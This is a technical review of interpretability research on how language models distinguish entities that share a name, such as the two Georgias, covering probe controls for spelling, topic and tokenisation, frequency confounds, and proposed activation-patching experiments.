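- A coreference system groups expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Buffalo Bills", "the Bills" and "the team". Each group then takes its entity from the mentions that the other two sources have identified.

In an article about the American football player Josh Allen, "his Buffalo tenure" refers to his team, the Buffalo Bills, while "based in Buffalo, New York" refers to the city. Labels in the data distinguish the two, so researchers can count every occurrence of "Buffalo" (F), those that refer to the city (pᵢF), and all mentions of the city, including "the Queen City" and "his hometown" (Eᵢ). The models learned only from this text, so the counts cover all their training data.

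Gottesman and colleagues compared the labels with string searches for 1,000 entities, using another language model to judge whether each passage mentioned the entity. Searches by label remained at least 97% correct as they returned more passages. A case-sensitive search for the entity's main name fell to 84%, and a search that ignored case and included alternative names fell to 27%. Adding alternative names finds more mentions of an entity, but also many passages about other things with those names.

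The labels also suggest that pᵢF and Eᵢ may have different effects. The largest model was more likely to answer correctly when more of the relevant passages named both entities explicitly, instead of using a pronoun or a description. The difference was small except for facts in more than 1,000 passages. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to record both counts.

Automatic labels may be least reliable for the names that matter most here. Provatorova, Bhargav and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*, tested eight entity linkers on names shared by a more common and a less common entity, such as the two Michael Jordans. On the less common entities, the best linker had an F-score of only 0.35, because linkers tended to choose the more common entity regardless of context. The linker used for LMEnt was not among the eight. If it has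 the same bias, its counts will be too high for dominant referents and too low for rare ones, and H will be too low. Researchers could check this by comparing its labels with the hyperlinks.

### A design that separates frequency from ambiguity

A useful study would start with a model whose training text is available, such as OLMo or one of the LMEnt models. Researchers would pair each referent of an ambiguous name with a control entity of the same kind, whose unambiguous name appears as often as the ambiguous name is used for that referent. If the training text uses "Oxford" 300 times for the town in Mississippi, the control could be another small American town with a unique name that appears about 300 times. Also matching the total count Eᵢ would make the comparison stricter.

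Wikipedia page views are easier to obtain than counts from training text, but they are a poor substitute. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained probes on the activations at entities' names to predict how many questions about each entity a model would answer correctly. Across six models, the predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for page views. Two entities with equal page views can therefore differ considerably in how much a model has learned about them.

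Matching discards every entity that has no suitable partner. A regression can use all of them, with one data point per referent:

score = a + b log(pᵢF) + c log Eᵢ + dH

Here d estimates the effect of ambiguity for entities that are equally common, both under this name and overall. The data must include ambiguous and unambiguous names of similar frequency, or the estimate will depend on extrapolation. Chan and colleagues removed one variable at a time from a regression and recorded how much worse it predicted the model's choices. The same check would work here. If removing H made almost no difference to the predictions for new names, ambiguity would explain little beyond frequency.

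The probe also needs equal numbers of examples for each referent. For "Ohio", researchers could train the probe on six of the river's 12 mentions and test it on the other six, do the same with 12 of the state's mentions, and repeat this with different samples. Equal samples don't change how often the language model saw each referent in training, so researchers still need to match referents by their frequency in the training text.

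Results for dominant and rare referents should be reported separately, because an average can hide a failure on the rare ones. For example, a probe might be right about 196 of the 198 mentions of the state but only 6 of the 12 mentions of the river. Its overall accuracy would be 96%, with 99% on the state and 50% on the river.

ShadowLink, Provatorova and colleagues' dataset for testing entity linkers, contains 904 names, each shared by one common referent and at least one less common one. It also includes a control group of rare entities whose names are mostly unambiguous. Each control entity has at most 56 links from other Wikipedia pages, the median for the less common referents, so the control entities are as a group at least as rare as those referents. Every linker was still more precise on the control group than on either the common or the less common referents of shared names.

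Rarity alone therefore can't explain the linkers' failures. Part of the gap may arise because an unambiguous name has fewer plausible candidates, and linkers may behave differently from a language model's activations. However, *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) reports the same bias towards popular entities in systems that retrieve documents to answer questions about entities with shared names.

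ShadowLink also includes sentences that give no clue to the referent, which reveal a linker's default choice. A study of activations could find a model's default by placing "Oxford" in such sentences and checking which referent's centroid is nearest to the activation. If the English city is nearest, correct results for that city are weak evidence that the model used the context, while correct results for Oxford, Mississippi, are stronger evidence because the context must have moved the activation away from its default.

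The most controlled test would change the training text. Researchers could use the LMEnt labels to make two versions of the same Wikipedia articles, one in which four similar towns keep their own names and one in which all four share an invented name, and then train a small model on each. Each town would have the same number of mentions in both versions, in almost identical contexts. The shared name would be about four times as common as the separate ones, so frequency would be unlikely to explain a lower score on it. However, the model trained on the separate names would still have an advantage, because the spelling alone identifies the town.

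## Spelling and topic as rival explanations

A probe can separate entities without detecting which entity a name refers to. It may rely on the spelling of the name or, when the spelling is the same, on the topic of the sentence.

### What spelling achieves on its own

On the full data, FastText scores nearly as high as Llama-2 7B in 20 dimensions (0.85 against 0.91), the same in ten (0.80), and higher in five (0.68 against 0.51). Sakata and colleagues report identical scores for FastText and GPT-2 at every size they tested from 20 to 200 dimensions. GPT-2 is much better than FastText at separating entities with the same name, so it presumably does worse on the rest of the data, possibly because its activations for a unique name vary with context.

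Even a score of 0.91 does not require context. About 82% of the sentences contain a name with only one referent in the data, so a lookup table of each name's most common referent would get all of these right. If it also got half of the other sentences right, its accuracy would be 91%. It would get at least half right for names with two candidates, because the more common one accounts for at least half the uses.

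### When one entity has several names

The experiment on mention variability reverses the test. A model that records only spelling should do badly when an entity's names look different. For an entity with n names, Sakata and colleagues measure the difference as

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ L(mᵢ, mⱼ) / max(|mᵢ|, |mⱼ|)

where the sum runs over all pairs of names and |m| is the length of a name in characters. L is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so D is an average. Turning "Emmys" into "Emmy Awards" takes six insertions, and the longer name has 11 characters, which gives 0.55. "Georgia" and "Sakartvelo" have a distance of 0.90, because only the "r" can stay in place.

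As with ambiguity, the team summarised each result as the area under an F1 curve, this time plotted against D. All vectors have 20 dimensions.

| | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.663 (layer 6) | 0.645 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.818 (layer 7) | 0.635 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.839 (layer 6) | 0.655 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.833 (layer 5) | 0.665 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.826 (layers 4 and 6) | 0.662 |
| FastText | 0.611 | |
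| One random vector per name | 0.413 | |
| One random vector per mention | 0.003 | |

Random vectors that change with every mention score almost nothing here, so inflation is not the concern it is for the ambiguity scores. Shared words and letters matter a good deal. FastText, which picks up the overlap between "Emmys" and "Emmy Awards", scores 0.2 higher than fixed random vectors, which treat the two names as unrelated. At their best layers, the four larger models score another 0.2 above FastText, which spelling alone does not explain, while GPT-2 scores only 0.05 above it.

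Part of the larger models' advantage could come from LDA, which uses the entity labels and can therefore favour directions that bring an entity's different names together. FastText's vectors also went through LDA, but they have only 300 dimensions, compared with 4,096 or more in the larger models, so LDA had less room to find such directions.

Spelling still affects the results. In all five models, F1 fell noticeably once D, the distance between the names, exceeded 0.8. Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 on such pairs, which include the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia and its other name, "Taugrés". If the activations reflected identity alone, this distance would not matter. However, very different names may also include rarer ones, and the experiment does not separate the effect of rarity from that of spelling.

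Llama-2 7B's score falls from 0.82 at layer 8 to 0.64 at layer 32, barely above FastText, although its score on shared names is highest at layer 32. The researchers suggest that next-word prediction causes the drop, and it could also explain the high score on shared names. "New Zealand Maori Rugby" is probably more likely than "Māori All Blacks" to come before "Union", so activations that reflect the next word would differ between these two names for the same team. Next-word prediction would not necessarily make the activations for the two Georgias similar, since sentences about them continue differently. If this is right, a high score on shared names in late layers is not good evidence that those layers represent the entity independently of its name.

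### The same fact under different names

Different names for one entity can also lead to different answers. Sakata's team gave Llama-2 7B prompts such as "[X] was founded in", using 20 organisations that each have similar names (D up to 0.3) and 20 that each have very different ones (D of 0.7 or more). In the group with similar names, an average of 71% of an organisation's names led to its most frequent answer, compared with 39% in the other group. The wrong answers were sometimes close, as when the model gave 1847 for "Holy Cross Brothers" and 1845 for "Brothers of Holy Cross".

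The team takes this as a sign that confused representations cause inconsistent answers, but it could equally mean that similar strings produce similar outputs. The measure also depends on how many names an organisation has, because one with two names cannot score below 50%, while one with five can score as low as 20%.

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested the same effect on a much larger scale, using questions whose correct answers were known. They took 14,672 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and asked 13 models about each fact under at least two names. The names came from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on The New York Times. Editors label many redirects by type, so the researchers could compare different kinds of name.

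Changing the name often changed whether the answer was right. Pythia 12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Sometimes the model was right only with the alternative name. It gave José García Castro's sport as baseball, but correctly answered football when the question called him "Pepillo II". Answers were most consistent for small spelling changes, such as a missing accent or full stop, and least consistent for aliases and abbreviations, especially initialisms. Misspellings and other common errors generally fell in between.

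We would expect this order if models reached facts through spelling, but the study's frequency counts complicate that explanation. For models with public training text, Nishida and colleagues used an entity linker to count how often an entity appears in the text under any name (Eᵢ in the earlier notation) and under a particular name (pᵢF). If a model stored each fact separately under each string, only the second count should predict accuracy. For Pythia 12B, accuracy had a correlation of 0.14 with the entity's total count when the name's count was held fixed, and 0.07 with the name's count when the total was held fixed. For main names alone, the correlations were 0.15 and about zero.

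What a model learns about an entity under one name therefore seems to help it answer questions that use another. But the correlations are small, and the total count includes near-identical spellings, so some of the help may come from shared letters. The study measured answers instead of activations. It also excluded names that matched another entity's label, so it did not test the effect of ambiguity.

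### One person in two scripts

In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked models directly whether two names belong to the same person. They took 601 people from Wikidata, each with a main name and an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. Both names were available in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi. They also paired each person's main name with someone else's name. The questions were in Marathi, Hindi or English, with three wordings each. They asked each question twice, swapping whether A or B meant yes, so that a preference for one letter could not raise a model's score.

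The study tested five open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2b, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small 24B and Sarvam-M 24B. In Marathi, Qwen recognised 35.1% of same-person pairs when names were in Latin letters but only 8.5% when they were in Devanagari. It correctly rejected over 99% of different-person pairs in both scripts. Gemma, by contrast, recognised 91.8% of same-person pairs in Marathi with Devanagari names but correctly rejected only 25.2% of different-person pairs. These accuracies partly reflect how readily each model answers yes.

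The researchers then trained a linear probe on Qwen's activations at the question mark, using only questions with both names in Latin letters. They tested it on Devanagari pairs for 120 other people. In Marathi, the probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on same-person and different-person pairs, was 0.925, while Qwen's own answers scored 0.525. Most of this difference arose because Qwen answered "yes" too rarely. Adding the same constant to its score for "yes" on every question raised its balanced accuracy to 0.879.

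A score of 0.925 looks like good evidence that the activations contain information about identity, but a classifier that saw only the spelling did slightly better. It used five features of the two Devanagari strings:

- the proportion of characters that match in sequence
- the overlap in characters
- the overlap in words or word pieces
- the difference in length
- whether the endings agree

Spelling gave a balanced accuracy of 0.933 for the Marathi names and 0.946 for the Hindi names, compared with 0.925 and 0.942 for the probe. Spelling worked well because most same-person pairs were a shorter and a longer form of one name, while the names in different-person pairs usually had little in common.

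The result depended on how the researchers chose the different-person names. In their original mapping, they matched people mainly by occupation and country, pairing Lady Gaga with Reese Witherspoon, for example. In the new mapping, they also looked for a person whose name was about as similar to the main name as the real alias was. They then retrained both classifiers. The English questions used the Devanagari names from the Marathi set, so both languages have the same spelling scores.

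| Language of the question | Different-person names matched on | Probe | Spelling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | Occupation and country | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| Hindi | Occupation and country | 0.942 | 0.946 |
| English | Occupation and country | 0.950 | 0.933 |
| Marathi | Spelling as well | 0.908 | 0.796 |
| English | Spelling as well | 0.879 | 0.796 |

With the new mapping, the probe outscored the spelling classifier by 0.11 in Marathi (95% interval 0.07 to 0.16) and 0.08 in English (0.03 to 0.14). It also correctly classified 65% of the Marathi pairs that the spelling classifier got wrong, compared with 25% under the original mapping. The activations therefore contain information that the five features miss.

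It's less clear that the probe detects identity. The researchers found an unrelated person's name with closely matching spelling for only 144 of the 601 people, because such names rarely resemble a name as much as its own longer form does. Spelling alone still scored well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Gopal and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe might detect subtler spelling patterns or how familiar a name is. The hardest cases are aliases that look quite different from the main name. Of the 18 such aliases among the 120 Marathi test pairs under the original mapping, the spelling classifier recognised four and the probe seven.

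Two other results suggest that Qwen's judgements depend on more than those features. For the 144 people with close matches, the new mapping lowered the spelling classifier's score from 0.800 to 0.680, but Qwen's AUROC for ranking same-person pairs above different-person pairs in Devanagari barely changed, from 0.755 to 0.753. The researchers also made up 600 people by recombining parts of real names. In English questions with Latin letters, Qwen accepted only 25.9% of the made-up same-person pairs, compared with 56.3% of the real ones, although spelling separated same-person from different-person pairs about equally well in both sets. But Qwen rejected nearly every made-up pair, so it may just have become more likely to answer no in general.

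Copying activations gave a similarly mixed result. When the researchers replaced Qwen's activation at the second name with one from a question that included Latin letters, the answer moved towards "same person" in all three languages. An activation from a question about somebody else moved the answer less in Marathi, but there was no clear difference in Hindi or English. Part of the effect may therefore be a general push towards answering yes. These tests used only 12 to 24 people per language.

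### Names with a token of their own

Spelling also determines how a model's tokenizer splits a name into tokens. A tokenizer may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran nearly 500,000 first names from Florida's voter register through the tokenizers of 12 language models. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12.

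Common, short names were the most likely to have their own token. A one-standard-deviation increase in the log of a name's frequency multiplied the odds by 2.94, and the same increase in length multiplied them by 0.51. After adjusting for frequency and length, the odds were still higher for men's names than for women's, and lower for names associated with Black or Hispanic voters than for those associated with white voters.

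Names of this kind are probably more ambiguous too. The more common a first name is, the more people it could refer to. Short forms also tend to omit the part that distinguishes one bearer from another. "Jordan" could mean a country, a river or anyone with that surname, while "Michael Jordan" excludes nearly all of them. The link between token count and ambiguity is an inference, and checking it would require entropies and token counts for the same set of names.

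If the link is real, it could distort a comparison of ambiguous and unambiguous names in either direction. A single-token name is already complete at layer 0, while the model must first combine the tokens of "Emilee". That would favour ambiguous names and could hide a harmful effect of ambiguity. But a long name may include a word that identifies the referent, as "Oxford, Mississippi" does, which would favour unambiguous names.

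Tokenisation may matter even when names are equally frequent and equally long. Nayeem and Rafiei matched 200 pairs of names on frequency, length and associated demographic group. Whether a name had its own token still predicted differences in how strongly the models' internal activations favoured words such as "excellent" in tasks like hiring. They could not observe how often each name occurred in the models' training text, so this does not show that tokenisation caused the differences.

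Researchers could compare ambiguous and unambiguous names with the same number of tokens, or add length and token count to a regression that already controls for frequency. They could also compare models with different tokenizers. About 19,000 first names are a single token for some models and several tokens for others, but each name has the same bearers regardless of the model. If the scores of these names change with their token counts across models, and change more than the scores of other names do, tokenization is a likely cause.

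### Separating identity from topic

When two entities share a name, its spelling, length and tokens are the same for both, so these features can't explain why a probe separates the entities. A difference in topic is still a possible explanation, because sentences about Georgia the country and Georgia the US state tend to use different words.

Readers also use words like "Atlanta" to tell which Georgia a sentence means, so it is reasonable for a model to do the same. But a probe could succeed by detecting a trace of "Atlanta" in the activation, even if the activation contained nothing about which Georgia is meant. Sakata and colleagues did not control for topic.

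If the probe relies only on topic, it should do about as well at other words in the sentence. Researchers can test this by training the same kind of probe on a neighbouring token, such as "visited" in "the minister visited Georgia". If guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the probe is right 90% of the time at the name and 86% at the neighbour, then 36 of the 40 percentage points gained over guessing are available without the name's activation. Only the remaining four are specific to it.

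A high score at the neighbouring word is hard to interpret when the model reads each sentence twice. In the second copy, "visited" comes after "Georgia" in the first copy, so attention may have copied the place's identity from there. Blocking attention from "visited" to the name would prevent direct copying, but the information could still reach "visited" through other tokens.

Replacing the name with a placeholder prevents its spelling from affecting the probe. For example, every "Georgia" becomes "this place", and the probe reads the activation at "place". Any distinction the probe can still make between entities comes from the context. A simpler control leaves out the language model and trains a classifier on counts of the surrounding words. Tufa and colleagues found that word counts predicted the type of an ambiguous name better than their probe did.

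Success with the placeholder would not prove that the model represents only topic, because "The capital of this place is Tbilisi" identifies the country without naming it, and a model may infer which country is meant. Comparing the activation at "place" with the centroids of thousands of entities, computed from real mentions, would help separate these explanations. If the country's centroid is the nearest, the context has probably identified the country. If the activation is merely closer to the country's centroid than to the state's, a broad topic such as the Caucasus could explain the result.

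Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, tested whether describing an object without naming it leads a model towards the name, using 200 everyday objects and three small models. In the middle layers, the activation after the description resembled the activation for the right name much more than it resembled the activations for ten similar control names. Other methods gave weaker evidence. Asking the model to describe the activation, as in Patchscopes, worked little better than chance, and copying a single activation halfway through the model had almost no effect on the output. The study also compared activations for a description and its paraphrase when a model could not produce the name but could pick out the right description. These activations were as consistent as usual in one model and possibly less consistent in another, while the result for the third was inconclusive. The names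 were common nouns, so the results may not apply to names of people and places.

Testing a probe on new topics can also help show what it has learned. Both Georgias have elections, football teams, universities and wine, so researchers could train a probe on sentences about politics and test it on sentences about sport. Its accuracy should drop sharply if it relies on words like "governor", and drop less if it detects which Georgia is meant. The test sentences still need some clue to the referent, but not one that appeared in the training sentences.

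At a minimum, all sentences from one Wikipedia article should be in the same set, either training or test, because they tend to share a subject and vocabulary. Sakata's team do not mention keeping articles together when they split the data, so their probe may have been trained on other sentences from many of the articles it was tested on.

The choice of candidates matters as much as the split. "Ohio" can mean a state or a river, and a word like "upstream" is enough to tell them apart. Activations also reflect an entity's field. In Llama-2 13B, Sakata and colleagues found that the nearest neighbour of Tesla, Inc. was Nissan, another carmaker. A stricter test would use namesakes of the same type and in the same field, such as two footballers or two politicians called John Smith, preferably from the same country and period. The cross-script study matched people by occupation and country, but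 their names were spelled differently, while Sakata's team compared identical names without matching their bearers' fields.

Few pairs of namesakes are that similar, so the sample would be small. Sentences that mention both referents can supply more examples. In "the senator from Georgia met the prime minister of Georgia", the two mentions have the same spelling and the same overall topic. If the prompt repeats the sentence, the activations at both mentions in the second copy can draw on the whole sentence. A probe that detects only the general topic should then give the same answer for both mentions. A probe that tells them apart could still be relying on "senator" and "prime minister", so the test should include sentences in which the nearest words fit either place, such as "she left Georgia for Georgia, swapping Atlanta for Tbilisi".

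## Whether the model uses the identity that can be read

Even a probe that passes every control and separates the two Georgias doesn't show that the model uses the difference. The model might answer a question about Georgia by taking a clue such as "Tbilisi" directly from the text, and then the activation at "Georgia" could have no effect on the answer.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation by copying that activation from one text into the model's run on another. If the output moves towards the answer that fits the first text, the later layers have used something in the copied activation. The activation also reflects the spelling of the name and the topic of the text, so finding out what the later layers used takes further controls.

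### Patching a name into a question

Sakata and colleagues ran a patching experiment on Llama-2 13B:

1. They ran the model on a sentence that mentions an entity, such as San Diego, and saved the activation at the last token of the name.
2. They wrote a second prompt that asks "Does X refer to A or B?" and offers San Diego and San Francisco as the options. Ten worked examples before the question led the model to answer with a single letter.
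3. They replaced the activation at "X" with the saved one, at the same layer it came from.
4. They checked whether the model chose the letter for San Diego.

The team did this for about 7,800 entities and for every layer. Without a patch, "X" is only a letter, and the model was right about 50% of the time. Patching in activations from layer 4, the best layer, raised this to about 74%. A model that identified the entity in roughly half the cases and guessed in the rest would have the same accuracy.

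Patching worked best at an earlier layer than the ones that best separated entities, which in this model were layer 6 for entities with several names and layer 10 for shared names. The reason may be that a later patch leaves the model fewer layers in which to use the activation (36 after layer 4, ten after layer 30), rather than that later activations contain less information.

Entities with better-separated activations also tended to have higher accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.18. On average, entities with an F1 0.1 higher had accuracy about 3 percentage points higher. Noise may partly explain the low correlation, because each entity's accuracy was estimated from an average of only 21 mentions. But even a strong correlation would not show that separation improves accuracy, since both could depend on how often the entity appears in the training text.

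The experiment doesn't settle whether the model uses the referent of an ambiguous name, because the wrong option was the entity with the nearest activations, such as San Francisco for San Diego, rather than another entity with the same name. A few of the nearest entities may have happened to share the name, as the University of Oxford might with the city, but the paper gives no separate result for them.

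Spelling alone could also produce many of the right answers. One of the worked examples asks whether "Michael Jordan" refers to Spain or to Michael Jordan, so the right option repeats the name. The model could answer such a question by matching the copied activation to the option with the same words. This is plausible because Morand and colleagues found that Phi-2 could often regenerate a name from one activation. The high accuracy at layer 4 also fits this explanation, because early activations have passed through fewer layers that could move them away from the original token.

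To help rule this out, researchers could describe the options without naming them, for example as "a city on the Mexican border" and "a city beside the Golden Gate". They could also patch in an activation computed from the name alone. If that worked equally well, the surrounding sentence would have contributed nothing.

In their other test of whether the model uses the identity, the team compared its answers about organisations with several names. The answers agreed 71% of the time for similar names and 39% for very different ones. This test concerns variability rather than ambiguity, and it shows only a correlation because the researchers did not change any activations. To test whether poorly grouped activations cause the inconsistent answers, they could copy the activation for one name into a prompt that uses the other and see whether the answer changes.

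### How models answer questions about shared names

A model's answers can show whether it has chosen the right entity for a name, but not how. In *Behavioral Testing*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) examined 49 names that belong both to a company and to something else, such as Jaguar, Apple, Nike and Amazon. They tested six models, including Llama-3 70B and GPT-4o, and kept only names for which every model could describe both meanings.

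The researchers first asked each model what names like "Jaguar", "Puma" and "Greyhound" have in common. If the model described the group as animals, they counted "animal" as its preferred reading. They then asked for a property that only one of the referents has, such as a founding year for the company or a top speed for the animal. In a second version, they added the type to the name, as in "company Apple". The table shows the average share of correct answers.

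| | Without a hint | With a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reading | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| Other reading | 74.5% | 85.1% |

Sedova and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards the preferred reading. However, the accuracy gap between the readings is 11 percentage points without the hint and 14 with it. If the models were mainly failing to choose the less common referent, the hint should have narrowed the gap. A simpler explanation is that they have less accurate information about that referent, or that its property is harder to recall. For example, the area of Cisco, a small place in Texas, is probably harder to recall than the year the company was founded. The hint improved accuracy for both readings, so ambiguity does seem to lower accuracy, but not clearly more for the less common reading.

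*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tests a harder situation, in which a model receives documents about several people or things with the same name. Its 36,098 questions have about three valid answers each on average. One question is when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama-2 7B combined them into one senator who served in 1929–30 "and again" a century earlier. GPT-4 named both men and gave each the right dates.

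The main score, entity-answer recall, measures how much of each correct answer appears together with the words that identify the entity it belongs to. With one document, all five models scored between 0.70 and 0.80. With documents about several entities that share a name, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B scored 0.47, Llama-2 7B 0.37, Llama-2 13B 0.24 and GPT-3.5 0.23.

Only part of this drop comes from confusing the namesakes. Adding two examples of complete answers to the prompt raised GPT-4's score to 0.65, so evidently it could often distinguish the namesakes but had not listed them all. Llama-2 13B also scored well below Llama-2 7B, although the two models separate shared names about equally well in their activations (0.89 and 0.88). This comparison is rough because Lee and colleagues may have used the chat versions, but it suggests that separable activations don't guarantee good answers.

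These models are old, but newer ones still sometimes assume the dominant referent. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) describes a "default entity trap", in which a model assumes the most widely known meaning even when the user has explicitly asked for another. For example, it might assume the American version of something instead of the British one, or a film instead of a radio programme. The evidence is a qualitative analysis of errors, which shows that the problem occurs but doesn't measure how often.

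Models also differ in whether they ask which entity a user means. *Who Gets Named* (2026) examines how often four models that cite web sources name individuals in several European markets. On questions about Ireland, GPT-5.6 Sol asked the user to clarify the question before it would answer in 66 of 105 cases. The other three models answered, and some of their answers were about Ohio, presumably because it also has a city called Dublin. GPT-5.6 Sol asked for clarification less often on Polish and Dutch questions (43 and 31 of 150) and never on the 195 Baltic ones.

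Developers can avoid the problem by giving the model more than a name. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), a database of 1.6 million entities extracted from a language model, gives the model a description of each entity along with its name. With only the name, a request for facts about "Munich" could produce facts about the city or the 2005 film.

A model that answers about the dominant referent may still have identified the name correctly. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a preference for popular entities in multiple-choice questions, where the options have different names. When the right answer was "none of the above", models chose it 11% of the time and chose the most popular entity 34% of the time. A similar preference could lead a model to answer about the better-known Georgia even if its activations correctly represented the other one.

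Spelling can also produce a default reading of a name. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected more than 12,000 real personal names that are one letter away from the name of something else, such as "Adomite", which resembles the mineral adamite. They placed the names in short texts that could be about either a person or a thing. Across 12 models, the share of these names recognised as personal was 20–40% lower than for common first names. They excluded names that exactly match another entity's, so these errors come from resemblance, not from shared names.

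None of these studies examines the models' activations. If a model gives an answer about Ohio, its activations may not have represented the Irish place, or they may have represented it without that information affecting the answer.

### Neurons that respond to ambiguous questions

A model could also represent that a question is ambiguous. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in chat versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B. They use "neuron" to mean a single number in the activation, not a unit inside an MLP.

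The researchers took ambiguous questions from two datasets, AmbigQA and SituatedQA, and paired each with a clearer version. For example, they made "Who was the president in 1989?" clear by adding "in Russia". They averaged the layer-14 activations of all the tokens in each question and trained a linear probe to distinguish the ambiguous questions from the clearer ones. They used 400 questions of each kind for training and 1,000 for testing.

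To find the most important neurons, they added random noise to those with the largest weights in the probe and measured how much its accuracy fell. This left one neuron in Mistral, one in Gemma and three in Llama, the same ones for both datasets. A new probe using only these neurons was nearly as accurate as the original.

The team then tested whether changing the neurons changes the model's behaviour. They selected 500 ambiguous questions per dataset that the model had answered directly, and pushed its activations in a direction associated with declining to answer. Each cell of the table gives the figure for AmbigQA first, then SituatedQA.

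| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Probe accuracy, all neurons | 93%, 94% | 91%, 95% | 95%, 97% |
| Probe accuracy, selected neurons | 90%, 92% | 89%, 94% | 92%, 97% |
| Declined after changing selected neurons | 18%, 24% | 52%, 50% | 13%, 12% |
| Declined after changing all neurons | 69%, 74% | 63%, 93% | 54%, 57% |

When the researchers pushed the selected neurons in the opposite direction, the models directly answered 17–56% of the questions they had previously declined. Probes trained on one dataset worked on the other, and they correctly classified 89–99% of 1,000 questions from a third dataset, TriviaQA, as clear.

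The probe may be getting these seemingly strong results by detecting the length of the question. The clear versions usually contain extra words, and Zhang and colleagues report no control for length. There is a specific reason to suspect this in Mistral, where the selected neuron is number 2070. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that Mistral 7B has enormous values at that same position for a few tokens, such as the first one in the text.

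Sun and colleagues found that such values stay nearly constant whatever the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this for the base model of the Mistral version that Zhang's team used. Replacing the values with their averages barely changed the model's predictions, while setting them to zero made the predictions extremely poor.

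A constant value at one token can't distinguish an ambiguous question from a clear one, but its average over the whole question can. If the first token has the value M and the others are close to zero, a question with T tokens has an average of

M / T

Lengthening a question from 10 tokens to 12 lowers the average by a sixth. A probe could therefore separate short, ambiguous questions from longer, clear ones without any information about ambiguity. The pattern is more complicated than this, because Mistral also has these values at punctuation and words such as "of". The high accuracy on TriviaQA doesn't rule out this explanation either, since its questions tend to be long.

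The explanation is untested, and it may not apply to the other two models, although Owen and colleagues found massive values in Gemma 7B as well. Researchers could easily check the explanation by measuring how well the number of tokens alone predicts the label, then testing the probe on ambiguous and clear questions of equal length. They could also use the activation at the last token instead of the average.

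The interventions are inconclusive. The researchers found the direction by comparing ambiguous questions that the model had declined with clear ones, so the direction may represent declining to answer rather than ambiguity. In one example, the changed Gemma model declined to name the prime minister of Iraq because it lacked up-to-date information, a reason unrelated to ambiguity. The comparisons also used larger groups of important neurons, not random ones. Mistral depends heavily on the values of the neuron that was changed, so changing it might alter the answers whatever it represents.

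Even a reliable ambiguity signal would not represent which entity a name refers to. It could be equally strong for "What is the capital of Georgia?" whether the user means the country or the state. The known-entity features in Gemma 2 similarly reflect whether a model can recall facts about an entity, not which entity it is. A model could also represent the wrong Georgia without any sign of doubt. The signal would still be useful for deciding when to ask a clarifying question, but it can't explain how a model chooses between two entities with the same name.

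### Patching between two bearers of one name

A direct test would take activations for the same name from two contexts that point to different entities, and check whether the model's answers change accordingly. The contexts might be "In the South Caucasus, Georgia" and "In the American South, Georgia". The clue comes before the name in both, so the text doesn't need to be repeated. Neither context mentions a capital, so the model can't copy the answer from it.

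Researchers would save the activation at "Georgia" from each context and substitute it for the activation at "Georgia" in a neutral prompt such as "The capital of Georgia is". If the model uses the information about the referent, the activation from the country context should make "Tbilisi" more likely, and the one from the state context should make "Atlanta" more likely. Spelling could not explain the difference, since the name is spelled the same way in both contexts.

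For each patch, the researchers could calculate

S = log P(Tbilisi) − log P(Atlanta)

and subtract S for the state's activation from S for the country's. Suppose the probabilities of "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta" are 0.70 and 0.20 after the first patch, and 0.10 and 0.85 after the second. S is then 1.25 and −2.14, so the difference is 3.39. A difference near zero would mean that the choice of activation had little effect on the answer.

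The model must also be able to recall both capitals, or a failure could reflect missing knowledge. Researchers could check this first with prompts that include a hint, as Sedova's team did, and keep only the names for which the model answers correctly about both entities.

Results for the two directions should be reported separately. If the neutral prompt already produces "Atlanta" 90% of the time, patching in an activation for the state can hardly raise that figure, so a correct answer after the patch is weak evidence. Patching in an activation for the country and getting "Tbilisi" is much stronger evidence, because the model usually answers "Atlanta" without the patch.

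An activation from the first context might carry only the topic, making the model more likely to mention any place in the Caucasus. To check this, researchers could also measure the probability of "Yerevan", the capital of neighbouring Armenia. If it rises as much as the probability of "Tbilisi", the patch has probably transferred little more than the topic. But the probability of "Tbilisi" could rise more even if the patch transferred only the topic, because later layers could combine the topic with the name "Georgia". The model would then still be using the context to choose the right place, but the patched activation would not yet specify which place the name refers to. Topic would be a less likely explanation if the namesakes came from the same field and country, such as two American politicians.

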